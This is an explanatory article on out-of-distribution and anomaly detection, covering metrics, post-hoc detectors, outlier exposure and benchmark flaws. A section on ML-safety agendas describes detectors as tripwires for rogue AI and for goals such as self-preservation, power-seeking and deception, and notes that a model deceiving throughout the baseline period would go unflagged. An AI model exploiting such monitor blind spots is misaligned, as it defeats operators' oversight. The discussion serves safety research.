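# Out-of-distribution and anomaly detection in the foundation-model era

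## What it means to detect an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing that an input differs from the data a machine-learning system was trained on. Anomaly detection is a broader term for finding single inputs or events that depart markedly from what is normal. Engineers want both because an alarm lets a person take over or the system fall back on a cautious default.

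An image classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has no way to return "neither", because its last layer turns the network's raw outputs into two probabilities that sum to one. Given a photograph of an aeroplane, it returns "cat" or "dog", possibly with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

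Training a cat-and-dog classifier on more photographs of cats and dogs would do little to help it handle a photograph of an aeroplane. The classifier relies on the closed-world assumption that every input comes from the same distribution as its training data. Users easily break this assumption. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which people upload selfies.

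### Kinds of unfamiliarity

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the kind of data the developers trained the system on or declared it fit for. Otherwise, it is out-of-distribution. In image research, an out-of-distribution input is nearly always a picture of something that belongs to none of the classifier's classes.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a benchmark suite, found no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data in earlier work and proposed one. The definition compares a second distribution with a reference distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. The second distribution is OOD if, for every δ between 0 and 1 and every ε above 0, some region contains more than δ of the second distribution's probability and less than ε of the reference distribution's. In other words, practically all of the new data fall in a region where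 the old data never do. A car with the label "car" is OOD for a collection of labelled animals, because that pair has probability zero there. The definition also works outside classification. For a system that rates how positive a film review is, a sentence about something other than films is OOD.

When a hospital begins to see older patients, its diagnostic system receives a different mix of scans. This change does not meet the strict test above because the old and new scans overlap. Engineers treat it as data drift, a change in the inputs over time, and measure it on batches.

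In semantic shift, the input shows something outside the known classes, like the aeroplane. In covariate shift, the input looks different but its correct label is still a known class, as with a blurry dog, a drawing of a dog, or a scan from another manufacturer's machine. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the blurry dog. Zhang and colleagues think not, since a good classifier ought to recognise it as a dog. Yang and colleagues agree for most image tasks but make an exception for high-risk ones such as medical imaging, where the operator may prefer a system that rejects anything unlike its training data. For such cases, they define the detector's targets as samples to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". On that reading, what counts as OOD depends partly on a decision by whoever deploys the system.

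Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how far they are from the known classes. A fox is near-OOD for the cat-and-dog classifier because it closely resembles the known classes, while the aeroplane is far-OOD. For classifiers of small everyday photographs, Zhang and colleagues divided the test sets by content, counting photographs of other objects as near and digits, textures and landscapes as far. With a thousand known classes, they could no longer divide the test sets by content, so they sorted them by how poorly detectors performed, which makes "near" mean roughly "hard to detect".

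An anomaly can occur without a change in the overall distribution. One cracked bottle on a production line is an anomaly even if the other bottles haven't changed. But someone must first define what counts as normal. In Yang and colleagues' example of a "not-hotdog" detector, French and American hotdogs are equally normal, while steaks, rice, cats and dogs are all anomalous. They distinguish sensory anomalies, where the object is the right one but its surface or appearance is abnormal, from semantic anomalies, where it is the wrong object. Their survey leaves aside contextual anomalies, which are unusual only in their setting, and collective anomalies, which are unusual only as a group. Both matter once a system runs continuously.

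### The neighbouring tasks

Several research communities have worked on much the same problem under different names. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) criticized them for working independently despite their shared concepts.

| Task | What the system learns from | What it must do | A typical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class learning | Examples of one normal class | Flag everything else | Learn one handwritten digit, then tell it from the other nine |
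| Open-set recognition | Several labelled classes | Name the known classes and flag unknown ones | Learn six digits, then face all ten |
| OOD detection | Usually several labelled classes | Name the known classes and flag unknown ones | Learn one set of photographs, then face images from other datasets |
| Outlier detection | The whole collection at once, with no separate training set | Pick out the odd minority | Find a few stray digits in a pile of one digit |

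Open-set recognition and OOD detection have the same entry in the third column because they address the same underlying problem, despite three differences listed by Yang and colleagues. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, whereas those in OOD detection bring in other datasets. Open-set researchers also discourage extra training data, because it would undermine the theoretical bound on risk. Finally, OOD detection covers a wider range of tasks and methods. Zhang and colleagues call the separation counterproductive, since researchers in each field develop and compare methods on their own benchmarks. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) also identifies the benchmark setup as the main difference.

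In one-class learning, the detector has to model normal data directly because there is only one class and so nothing to classify. When the training data has several labelled classes, a developer can instead train a classifier and check its outputs for signs that an input is unfamiliar.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures

Most detectors reduce to a number and a cut-off. The detector computes an OOD score S(x) for the input x, and flags x if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold that the operator picks. A low threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs and raises more false alarms. (Some papers score familiarity instead and flag the low values, which amounts to the same thing with the sign reversed.)

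Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. Suppose three ID images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one OOD and one ID image, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scoring would give about 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which 90% and above is excellent and anything under 60% is a fail.

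Detection depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so a score that is useless as a measure of confidence can still be a decent detector. The digit classifier gave random noise a probability of 91%, yet it separated that noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because the real digits mostly got even higher probabilities.

The other common measure, FPR@95, is the false positive rate at one fixed threshold, but papers disagree about which class is positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and report the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, treats ID inputs as positive. It sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and reports the share of OOD inputs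 the detector also accepts. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses this older convention.

The choice of positive class does not affect AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed this with the identity P(S > E) = P(−E > −S), where S is the score of a normal input and E that of an abnormal one. But the choice can change FPR@95 greatly. If a detector gives 90% of OOD images higher anomaly scores than every ordinary image, and the other 10% are lookalikes whose scores have the same distribution as those of ordinary images, its AUROC is 95% under either convention. With ID as positive, the threshold flags 5% of ordinary images and lets through 95% of the lookalikes, which is 9.5% of all OOD images, so the FPR@95 is 9.5%. With OOD as positive, the detector has to flag half the lookalikes to catch 95% of OOD images, so it also flags half the ordinary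 images and its FPR@95 is 50%.

From here on, FPR@95 means the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, unless the text says otherwise.

### When hazards are rare

Benchmarks tend to contain many ordinary and many unfamiliar inputs. The ODIN paper defined its "detection error" on the assumption that the two are equally likely. In deployment, the dangerous cases may be one in ten thousand, so most of the alarms from a detector with a good benchmark score can still be false.

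Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are hazardous, and its detector catches 95% of the hazards at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector raises 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones (5% of the 999,900 harmless inputs), so about 0.2% of the alarms, or one in 527, are real. A reviewer who spent a minute on each alarm would need more than 800 hours to find the 95 hazards, and would not see the five that the detector missed.

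By benchmark standards this is an excellent detector. Its detection error, with hazards and ordinary inputs equally likely, is 5%. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 99%. Neither figure moves when hazards become rarer, because both describe the two groups separately. The share of real alarms does move:

real share = r·h / (r·h + f·(1 − h))

where h is the share of hazardous inputs, r the share of hazards caught and f the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%, some 500 times lower. Hendrycks and Gimpel had warned in 2016 that the AUROC is not ideal when one class is much commoner than the other. For that reason they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real. A detector that guesses at random scores about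 the base rate on that measure, which here would be 0.01%.

An OOD score measures how unfamiliar an input is, not how dangerous it is. Many unfamiliar inputs are harmless, and a dangerous one can look ordinary. The example favors the detector by treating its score as a measure of danger.

### What researchers asked for in 2021 and 2022

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) set out a research agenda that gave anomaly detection a prominent place under the heading of monitoring. Their model was the high reliability organisation, such as a nuclear power plant crew or an air traffic control centre, which runs something dangerous and mostly avoids catastrophe. They expected that such organisations might one day operate powerful AI systems and would need detectors to warn them of hazards.

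Such detectors would have to combine high recall, meaning that they catch most hazards, with a low false-alarm rate. Otherwise operators would develop alarm fatigue and start ignoring the warnings, which is likely with 50,000 false alarms for 95 real ones. The agenda gives no numbers for "high" and "low", but the arithmetic above suggests that for rare hazards the false-alarm rate has to be far below the 5% that would look respectable in a benchmark.

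Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted detectors to catch new forms of misuse, including social manipulation, cyberattacks and research on novel weapons. Malicious users have reason to try new methods because familiar ones are easier to spot and block, so a list of known abuses will always be out of date. A system that detected such an attempt would switch to a fail-safe and pass the case to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues recognized that attackers might use machine learning themselves to get past the detector. Zhang and colleagues later cited work in which adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to fool a model, easily compromised existing OOD detectors.

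An operator learns little from an alarm alone. The agenda therefore called for possible explanations of how an anomaly arose, or at least help in locating it, and for triage to separate negligible nuisances from potential hazards. Triage would ease the base-rate problem. If a second, independent check dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the example and kept 95% of the real ones, about 500 false alarms and 90 real ones would remain, so roughly one alarm in seven would be real. But the check would have to distinguish dangerous inputs from harmless ones, which is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs.

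According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the central difficulty was that existing methods struggled to learn representations that work for anomalies nobody has seen before. For example, they reported that detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably identify previously unseen random noise as anomalous, though a person would spot it at a glance. They cited *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which proposed training detectors on a separate set of outliers in the hope that the detectors would also recognize other kinds. That evidence was almost three years old when they cited it, and later benchmarks tested noise images again.

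The next year, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) set out larger hopes for anomaly detection in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing how AI might cause a permanent catastrophe. A successful detector would reliably detect and triage rogue AI systems with substantial lead time. It would also provide tripwires for AI systems not yet considered safe, and help reveal undesirable goals that a model had developed unexpectedly, such as preserving itself, seeking power or deceiving people. Outside AI systems, detectors would continually scan hospitals for new biological hazards and watch for unusual signs from weapons facilities or suspicious shipments of weapon components.

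The same paper shows how demanding this is by counting "nines of reliability". An event that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. A detector that catches 95% of hazards has 1.3. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that some level is good enough for ordinary risks, but they want the nines to keep increasing for a catastrophe that must never happen.

Both papers describe a standard to aim at, and neither claims that any detector of the time met it. Some of their hopes for anomaly detection also assume, without much examination, that dangerous things will look unusual. The 2021 agenda suggested that anomaly detectors could help to spot models that deceive people or state falsehoods. That is plausible for a model that is honest most of the time. But if a model routinely deceived people during the period that the operators took as normal, deception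 would be part of the baseline, and the detector would not flag it. Hendrycks and Mazeika were more tentative about this use in places, writing that anomaly detection could "possibly" help to detect deception in the future.

The agenda's tractability rating for anomaly detection fell from three dots, the top mark, in 2021 to two in 2022. Under the agenda's key, three dots meant that a large research effort would be highly fruitful and that there were obvious easy gains. The agenda describes its ratings as rough estimates and gives no reason for the change.

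## Scores computed from a trained classifier

A developer can turn a trained classifier into an OOD detector without retraining it. Post-hoc methods compute an OOD score from one or more sets of values that the network produces while classifying an input, and they differ mainly in which values they use.

Take a classifier of cats, dogs and rabbits. Its layers turn a photograph into a list of numbers h, the features, usually several hundred or a few thousand long. Each feature is the activation of one unit in the second-to-last layer. The last layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, which yields one number per class. These numbers are the logits:

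f = Wᵀh + b

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Both steps lose information. A common image network, ResNet-18, has 512 features but only ten logits when there are ten classes, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing the logits. The softmax then keeps the differences between logits but drops their overall level. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) attributed the weakness of many detectors to these losses. On one network, they found that scores computed from the features did well on textures but poorly on photographs of plants and animals that required fine distinctions between species.

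Most of the experiments below used networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 or 100 classes) or on ImageNet-1k (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The papers report FPR@95 under the older convention, with ID as positive. This section calls that figure the "miss rate", since it is the share of OOD images accepted as ID. The figures are claims from the papers that proposed the methods, and the proposers chose the test sets and the competing methods.

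### Softmax probability and ODIN

The simplest score is the negative of the maximum softmax probability, S(x) = −maxᵢ pᵢ. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. It did much worse with a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text. On words from blogs, the AUROC was 61%, and the tagger's average confidence was 93%, though they noted that the blogs were unusually close to the training text. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* still described the method as a hard-to-beat baseline.

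Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed the high confidences to the exponential function in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. With two classes, a difference of 5 already gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 99.3%, and doubling the difference to 10 raises it only to 99.995%.

ODIN first divides all logits by a constant T, the temperature:

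pᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

At T = 1000, the probabilities of the N classes are all close to 1/N, and the largest is approximately 1/N + (f_max − f_mean)/(N·T). This score ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the average logit, and it no longer compresses the differences between inputs whose top probability would otherwise be near 100%.

ODIN's second step changes the image itself. It computes how the score responds to each pixel and moves every pixel a tiny distance ε in the direction that makes the network more confident:

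x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_ŷ(x; T))

Here ŷ is the predicted class. The detector then scores x̃ in place of x. This works because the nudge tends to raise the score of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones. The ODIN paper reported that the miss rate fell from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against crops from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Results were much weaker in harder settings. With a different network, trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against whole TinyImageNet pictures shrunk to size, the miss rate fell from 79.2% to 55.9%.

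The ODIN paper tuned the method's two settings on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD test set, trying ten temperatures and 21 values of ε. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, objected that a developer often has no such images in advance. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) pointed out that this procedure yields a separate ε for every OOD dataset in the benchmark, and changed the search so that it needs only in-distribution images. The ODIN paper reported that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter, which weakens the objection, but the developer would still need some outliers to tune on.

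### The energy score

Changing the softmax temperature cannot recover the overall level of the logits. Suppose one photograph produces the logits (4, 1, 0) and another produces (14, 11, 10). The differences between the logits are the same, so at any given temperature the softmax assigns both photographs the same probabilities. At T = 1, the maximum probability is 0.936 for both.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the score

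E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ/T)

which they called the energy, after a quantity in physics. They usually set T to 1. The sum is the denominator of the softmax, so the score costs almost nothing extra. The log-sum-exp of the first photograph is 4.07 and that of the second 14.07, so their energies are −4.07 and −14.07. High energy counts as unfamiliar, and a detector would flag the first photograph before the second. Log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum, always a little above the largest logit.

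The softmax score turns out to be the energy with something added back:

log maxᵢ pᵢ = E(x) + f_max(x)

For the first photograph, that is −4.07 + 4 = −0.07, the logarithm of 0.936. Familiar images tend to have a high top logit and a low energy, so the two terms move in opposite directions and much of the signal cancels. Liu and colleagues illustrated this with one image from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers. Their maximum probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

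Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution, because training pushes down the energy of the images it uses. But the training loss alone cannot fix the level of the energy score, since adding a constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy without changing the softmax or the loss. Networks do seem to learn higher logits for familiar images in practice, but this has to be established by experiment.

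In the experiments, switching from the softmax score to energy reduced the average miss rate of a network trained on CIFAR-10 from 51.0% to 33.0% over six OOD datasets. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and the AUROC on textures fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Energy mostly improved the ranking near the threshold at which the miss rate is measured.

### Distances between features

Scores based on logits cannot use the feature directions that the last layer ignores. Distance scores instead measure how far an image lies from the training images in feature space.

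Lee and colleagues computed the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, which records how widely the features spread around those averages in each direction. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class, measured in units of that spread:

S(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

If the training features have variance 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a step of length 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the score in the first direction and 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second.

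The score is a natural measure if the features of each class follow a multidimensional bell curve, or Gaussian. Lee and colleagues justified this assumption with the classical result that if every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax. They concluded that the features of a softmax classifier "might" be Gaussian too, and found that choosing the class with the nearest average was about as accurate as the original classifier. But other distributions also lead to a softmax, so a softmax output does not show that the features are Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a standard test of normality on a network's features and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class. The score can still rank images usefully even if the assumption is wrong.

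Lee and colleagues added two refinements. The first shifts the pixels slightly, as ODIN does, but towards the nearest class average. The second computes the score at several layers and combines the results with weights fitted on validation samples. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the bare Mahalanobis score had a miss rate of 45.5%, better than the softmax score's 67.5% but much worse than ODIN's 13.5%. With both refinements, the miss rate fell to 3.6%.

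SVHN's digits look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. When the unfamiliar images resemble the known classes, the plain distance often fails, and Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, worked out why. They split the distance into a sum over independent directions,

Σ_d l_d² / λ_d

where l_d is the displacement from the class average along direction d and λ_d the variance there. In a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images lay clearly farther away in the 120 directions with the greatest variance. In all the remaining directions, familiar and unfamiliar images had similar distances. Those directions still counted towards the total and drowned out the useful ones. One can imagine some of them recording lighting or background, which vary as much among known objects as among unknown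 ones.

Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring class labels, and subtracts the distance to it:

S(x) = min_c [MD_c(h) − MD₀(h)]

MD_c is the distance to class c from the formula above, and MD₀ is the distance to the whole set. In directions unrelated to class, the two Gaussians nearly coincide and their contributions cancel. Ren and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data whose unfamiliar points differed in only one direction, and the AUROC rose from 83.1% to 100%.

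On real images the gain was smaller. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, barely above the 80.1% of the maximum softmax probability. On a benchmark of genetic sequences, it raised the AUROC from 53.1% to 69.0%. The plain distance got worse on that benchmark as the classifier became more accurate, and its AUROC fell from 66.2% early in training to 53.1% at the end. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained networks, however, the plain distance matched or beat the relative distance in several tests.

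*Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the relative Mahalanobis distance still depends on statistical assumptions that often fail on other data, and that it performs worse with many features because their correlations become hard to estimate. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) addresses this difficulty by adjusting the covariance matrix dynamically. In its near-OOD tests with ResNet-18, the adjustment raised the average AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance from 68.8% to 79.8% and also improved the relative distance. The gains for both distances suggest that the covariance estimate was itself a weakness.

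A detector can also do without any assumption about shape. Sun and colleagues store the feature vectors of the training images, each scaled to length one, and measure how far a new image z is from its k-th nearest neighbour among them:

S(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" scores an input by its distance to the k-th nearest training image in feature space, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image. The method has to store the training features and search them for each input, but approximate search keeps this to milliseconds even for very large collections.

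On the same CIFAR-10 network, nearest neighbours had an average miss rate of 29.2%, against 37.9% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis was better on three of the five OOD datasets, including SVHN (9.2% against 28.0%), but its average was higher because it did much worse on the other two, such as the scene photographs of Places365 (83.5% against 47.8%).

The method also depends on how the network arranges its features. Sun and colleagues found that the raw nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on an ordinary classifier, and credited the method's success to scaling the feature vectors and to compact classes. They made the classes compact with contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. This lowered the nearest-neighbour miss rate to 11.1%, compared with 16.5% for a Mahalanobis detector on the same features. Because this version needs contrastive training,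 it cannot simply be added to any existing classifier.

### Combining features and logits

Some feature scores are limited because they don't account for which class an image resembles. Wang and colleagues designed ViM (virtual-logit matching) to use both feature and class information.

First, the method finds the few directions in which the training features vary most, called the principal space. It does this after moving the origin of the feature space so that the bias term drops out. The part of a new image's feature vector that lies outside the principal space is the residual r. A familiar image should have a short one. Next, ViM turns the length of the residual into an extra logit, α‖r‖, as though the classifier had a class called "none of these". The constant α makes this virtual logit equal, on average over training images, to the largest real logit. Without it, the virtual logit could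 be so small that the softmax would bury it. The OOD score is the softmax probability of the virtual class:

ViM(x) = exp(α‖r‖) / (Σᵢ exp(fᵢ) + exp(α‖r‖))

With the same logits (4, 1, 0) and a virtual logit of 2, the virtual class gets a probability of 11%. If the residual is three times as long, the virtual logit is 6 and the probability is 87%, although the real logits have not changed.

Wang and colleagues showed that this ranks images in exactly the same order as a simpler expression:

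α‖r‖ − log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

ViM adds to the energy score a penalty that grows as an image's features extend in directions where training images had almost no component. On a network trained on ImageNet, its AUROC averaged 90.9% over four OOD datasets, compared with 86.6% for the next-best method.

### Reshaping the activations

Another group of methods keeps the energy score but alters the features or weights that feed into it. Suppose four units feed the logit for "cat" with weights (2, 2, 1, 1). A photograph of a cat produces the activations (1.0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), and a photograph of something unknown produces (0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 2.6). Both give a logit of 4.0, so a score based on this logit is the same for both.

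*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) caps each activation h at a constant c, replacing it with min(h, c). With c = 1, the cat's logit stays at 4.0, while the unknown image's drops to 2.4. The idea came from plotting each unit's average activation in an ImageNet network. The averages were nearly level across units for familiar images but varied widely for unfamiliar ones, with a few very high spikes. Sun and colleagues modelled both cases mathematically and showed that capping reduces activations more when they are more spread out and more skewed towards high values.

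ReAct sets the cap c so that 90% of the activations on ordinary data fall below it. This reduced the energy score's average miss rate from 58.4% to 31.4% on ImageNet, but only from 35.6% to 32.9% on CIFAR-10. Setting the cap too low can do harm. With the cap at the 65th percentile, the miss rate was 74.6%, worse than with no cap. Capping at the 90th percentile lowered classification accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, but the system can avoid this loss by using the uncapped features to classify the images it accepts.

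Sun and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar images cause spikes because of batch normalization, a common component that rescales each activation by its average and spread over the training data. Those statistics do not fit unfamiliar images. When the researchers substituted statistics computed from a batch of OOD images, the spikes disappeared and detection became almost perfect on some datasets. A deployed detector could not do this, because it would have to know already which images were OOD. In their follow-up, networks with two other kinds of normalization showed similarly erratic activations, and ReAct helped there too. Batch normalization is therefore probably one cause among several, and the paper does not establish where the skew comes from.

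Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, located the trouble in the weights as well. For each unit and class, they average the product of weight and activation over the training data. They keep the weights with the largest average contributions and set the others to zero:

f = (M ⊙ W)ᵀh + b

M is a grid of ones and zeros that marks the weights to keep, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If the cat photograph in the example is typical, the third and fourth units contribute little, so DICE drops them. The cat photograph's logit is then 3.6 and the unknown image's is 1.0.

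According to Sun and Li, a familiar class depends on a small subset of units, while an unfamiliar image activates many others at random. Summing over all the units makes the logits of unfamiliar images vary widely, and some reach the range of familiar ones. DICE narrows that variation by dropping the unimportant weights. The ReAct explanation is that activations are too high, and the DICE explanation is that units that should not count add noise. Both can be true, and the measurements support this. On ImageNet, DICE alone had a miss rate of 34.8%, a little worse than ReAct, and combining the two lowered it to 27.3%. On CIFAR-100, DICE was clearly better, with a miss rate of 49.7% against 62.3% for ReAct.

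ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), chooses which activations to keep separately for each image. It removes a large portion of them and lightly adjusts the rest. If it kept the two largest activations in the example, the cat's logit would be 3.6 and the unknown image's 3.0 before any adjustment. The gap is narrower than with ReAct or DICE because ASH would keep the spike of 2.6. The paper nonetheless claimed that ASH combined with the energy score outperformed all contemporary methods in experiments on three ID and ten OOD datasets.

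SCALE, the method of *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), keeps ASH's rescaling but skips the pruning. Multiplying all of an image's activations by the same positive number leaves the order of the classes unchanged (apart from the effect of the bias), which fits the paper's claim that SCALE does not reduce accuracy. The multiplier has to differ between images, because a fixed one would stretch familiar and unfamiliar scores more or less alike. The paper bases the method on differences between the activation patterns of ID and OOD data. If the cat's activations were multiplied by 3 and the unknown image's by 2, logits of 4.0 and 4.0 would become 12.0 and 8.0.

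SCALE also claimed state-of-the-art detection. If that holds, pruning noisy activations is not essential and probably isn't the reason for ASH's success. The same paper also applied the idea to training with a method called ISH, which reportedly improved detection further.

### Training on example outliers

All the scores so far depend on differences that the classifier learned by accident, since nobody trained it to respond differently to unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure trains it to do so. The method needs a second collection of images that belong to none of the known classes. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* adds a term for them to the usual classification loss:

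L = E_in[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ(x′)]

The first term rewards the right label y on ordinary images x. The second is smallest when all K classes get the same probability on an outlier x′, so it trains the network to spread its probability evenly on outliers. The weight λ balances the two. With three classes, the lowest possible loss on an outlier is 1.10, when each class gets one third. An outlier with the logits (4, 1, 0) has a loss of 2.40, and training will push its top probability down.

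An outlier with the logits (14, 11, 10) also costs 2.40, because this loss too works through the softmax. Liu and colleagues accordingly wrote a version that trains the energy itself. It keeps the classification loss and adds

λ · ( E_in[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + E_out[max(0, m_out − E(x′))²] )

Training penalizes ordinary images with energy above m_in and outliers with energy below m_out, where m_in should be lower than m_out. With m_in = −10 and m_out = −5, an ordinary image with the logits (4, 1, 0) has an energy of −4.07 and a penalty of about 35. An outlier with the logits (14, 11, 10) has an energy of −14.07 and a penalty of about 82. Training lowers the energy of the ordinary image and raises that of the outlier, which makes room for a threshold between them.

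This extra training reduced the miss rate more than the change from softmax to energy did. On CIFAR-10, the energy score without extra training missed 33.0% of OOD images on average, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure and 3.3% for the energy version. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the network for only ten rounds and reported similar classification accuracy afterwards.

A long-standing objection is that a network trained this way may learn only the outliers it was shown. The ODIN paper had already argued against simply enlarging the training set, since there are infinitely many kinds of unfamiliar image. Wang and colleagues likewise saw it as an advantage that ViM uses no outliers and so cannot become biased towards them. Supporters reply that a diverse collection of outliers teaches the network something general. The results offer some support for this, since the network did well on all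 six test datasets without training on those datasets themselves.

The strength of that reply depends on the outliers used in training. Liu and colleagues took theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection scraped from the web, and removed the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. Their test sets consisted largely of scenes, textures and house numbers. The collection probably contains plenty of scenes and textures, so a miss rate of 3.3% is good evidence of how the method handles unfamiliar things that resemble what is already on the web, but much weaker evidence of how it handles a kind of input that nobody has thought to collect.

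## Near-OOD benchmarks and the OpenOOD suite

Researchers mostly tested these methods on images they chose themselves, so the results are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the test sets used in more than 100 recent papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition and found no consistent choice. A shared benchmark addresses this problem by fixing the test images in advance.

To build a benchmark, researchers choose a labelled image dataset as the in-distribution (ID) set and several other datasets as OOD sets. They then remove any OOD images that show an ID class. They also set aside some images for tuning the detectors' hyperparameters, so that the test images aren't used for tuning.

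For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near-OOD sets, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD sets. They removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 scenes that overlapped with known classes. For tuning, they held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes absent from the test. Methods that train on example outliers use a separate collection of 597 classes, also absent from the test.

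### Flaws in the early test sets

A detector can score well for the wrong reason if the OOD images differ from the ID images in some trivial way. The ODIN paper used images from TinyImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. Resizing left obvious artefacts, which a detector could use instead of the images' content. Zhang and colleagues left these sets out. They also criticized tuning a detector on the OOD data used to test it, which the ODIN paper had done.

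ImageNet-O has a different bias because its images were selected for being ones that a ResNet-50, a common image network, confidently assigned to a known class. This makes the set especially hard for the softmax score on that network, so it is a poor basis for comparing the softmax score with other methods.

Many images in the common OOD sets for ImageNet-1k contain objects from its 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each set for *In or Out?* (2023) and found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places (scenes), 57.0% from Species (plants, animals and fungi) and 25.6% from Textures. Only OpenImage-O (4.9%) and a set of iNaturalist plant photographs (2.5%) were fairly clean.

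Some of this contamination came from overlapping class names. For example, "hayfield" was an unknown class in Places, although "hay" is a known class in ImageNet. In other cases, the picture also contained a known object, such as a plate next to a table knife.

Contamination, where out-of-distribution test images also contain known objects, penalizes good classifiers. In one photograph of a flying fox, which was not a known class, a vision transformer confidently recognized the oranges in the background, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the flying fox as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as correct. For one strong detector tested on Species, more than 85% of the apparent errors were images that contained known objects.

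A detector that agreed with the human inspectors about every image would therefore get a mediocre score. On Species, if it treated known objects there like any others, it would accept about 95% of the 57% of images that contain them. That gives a miss rate of about 54%. (As before, the miss rate is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images.)

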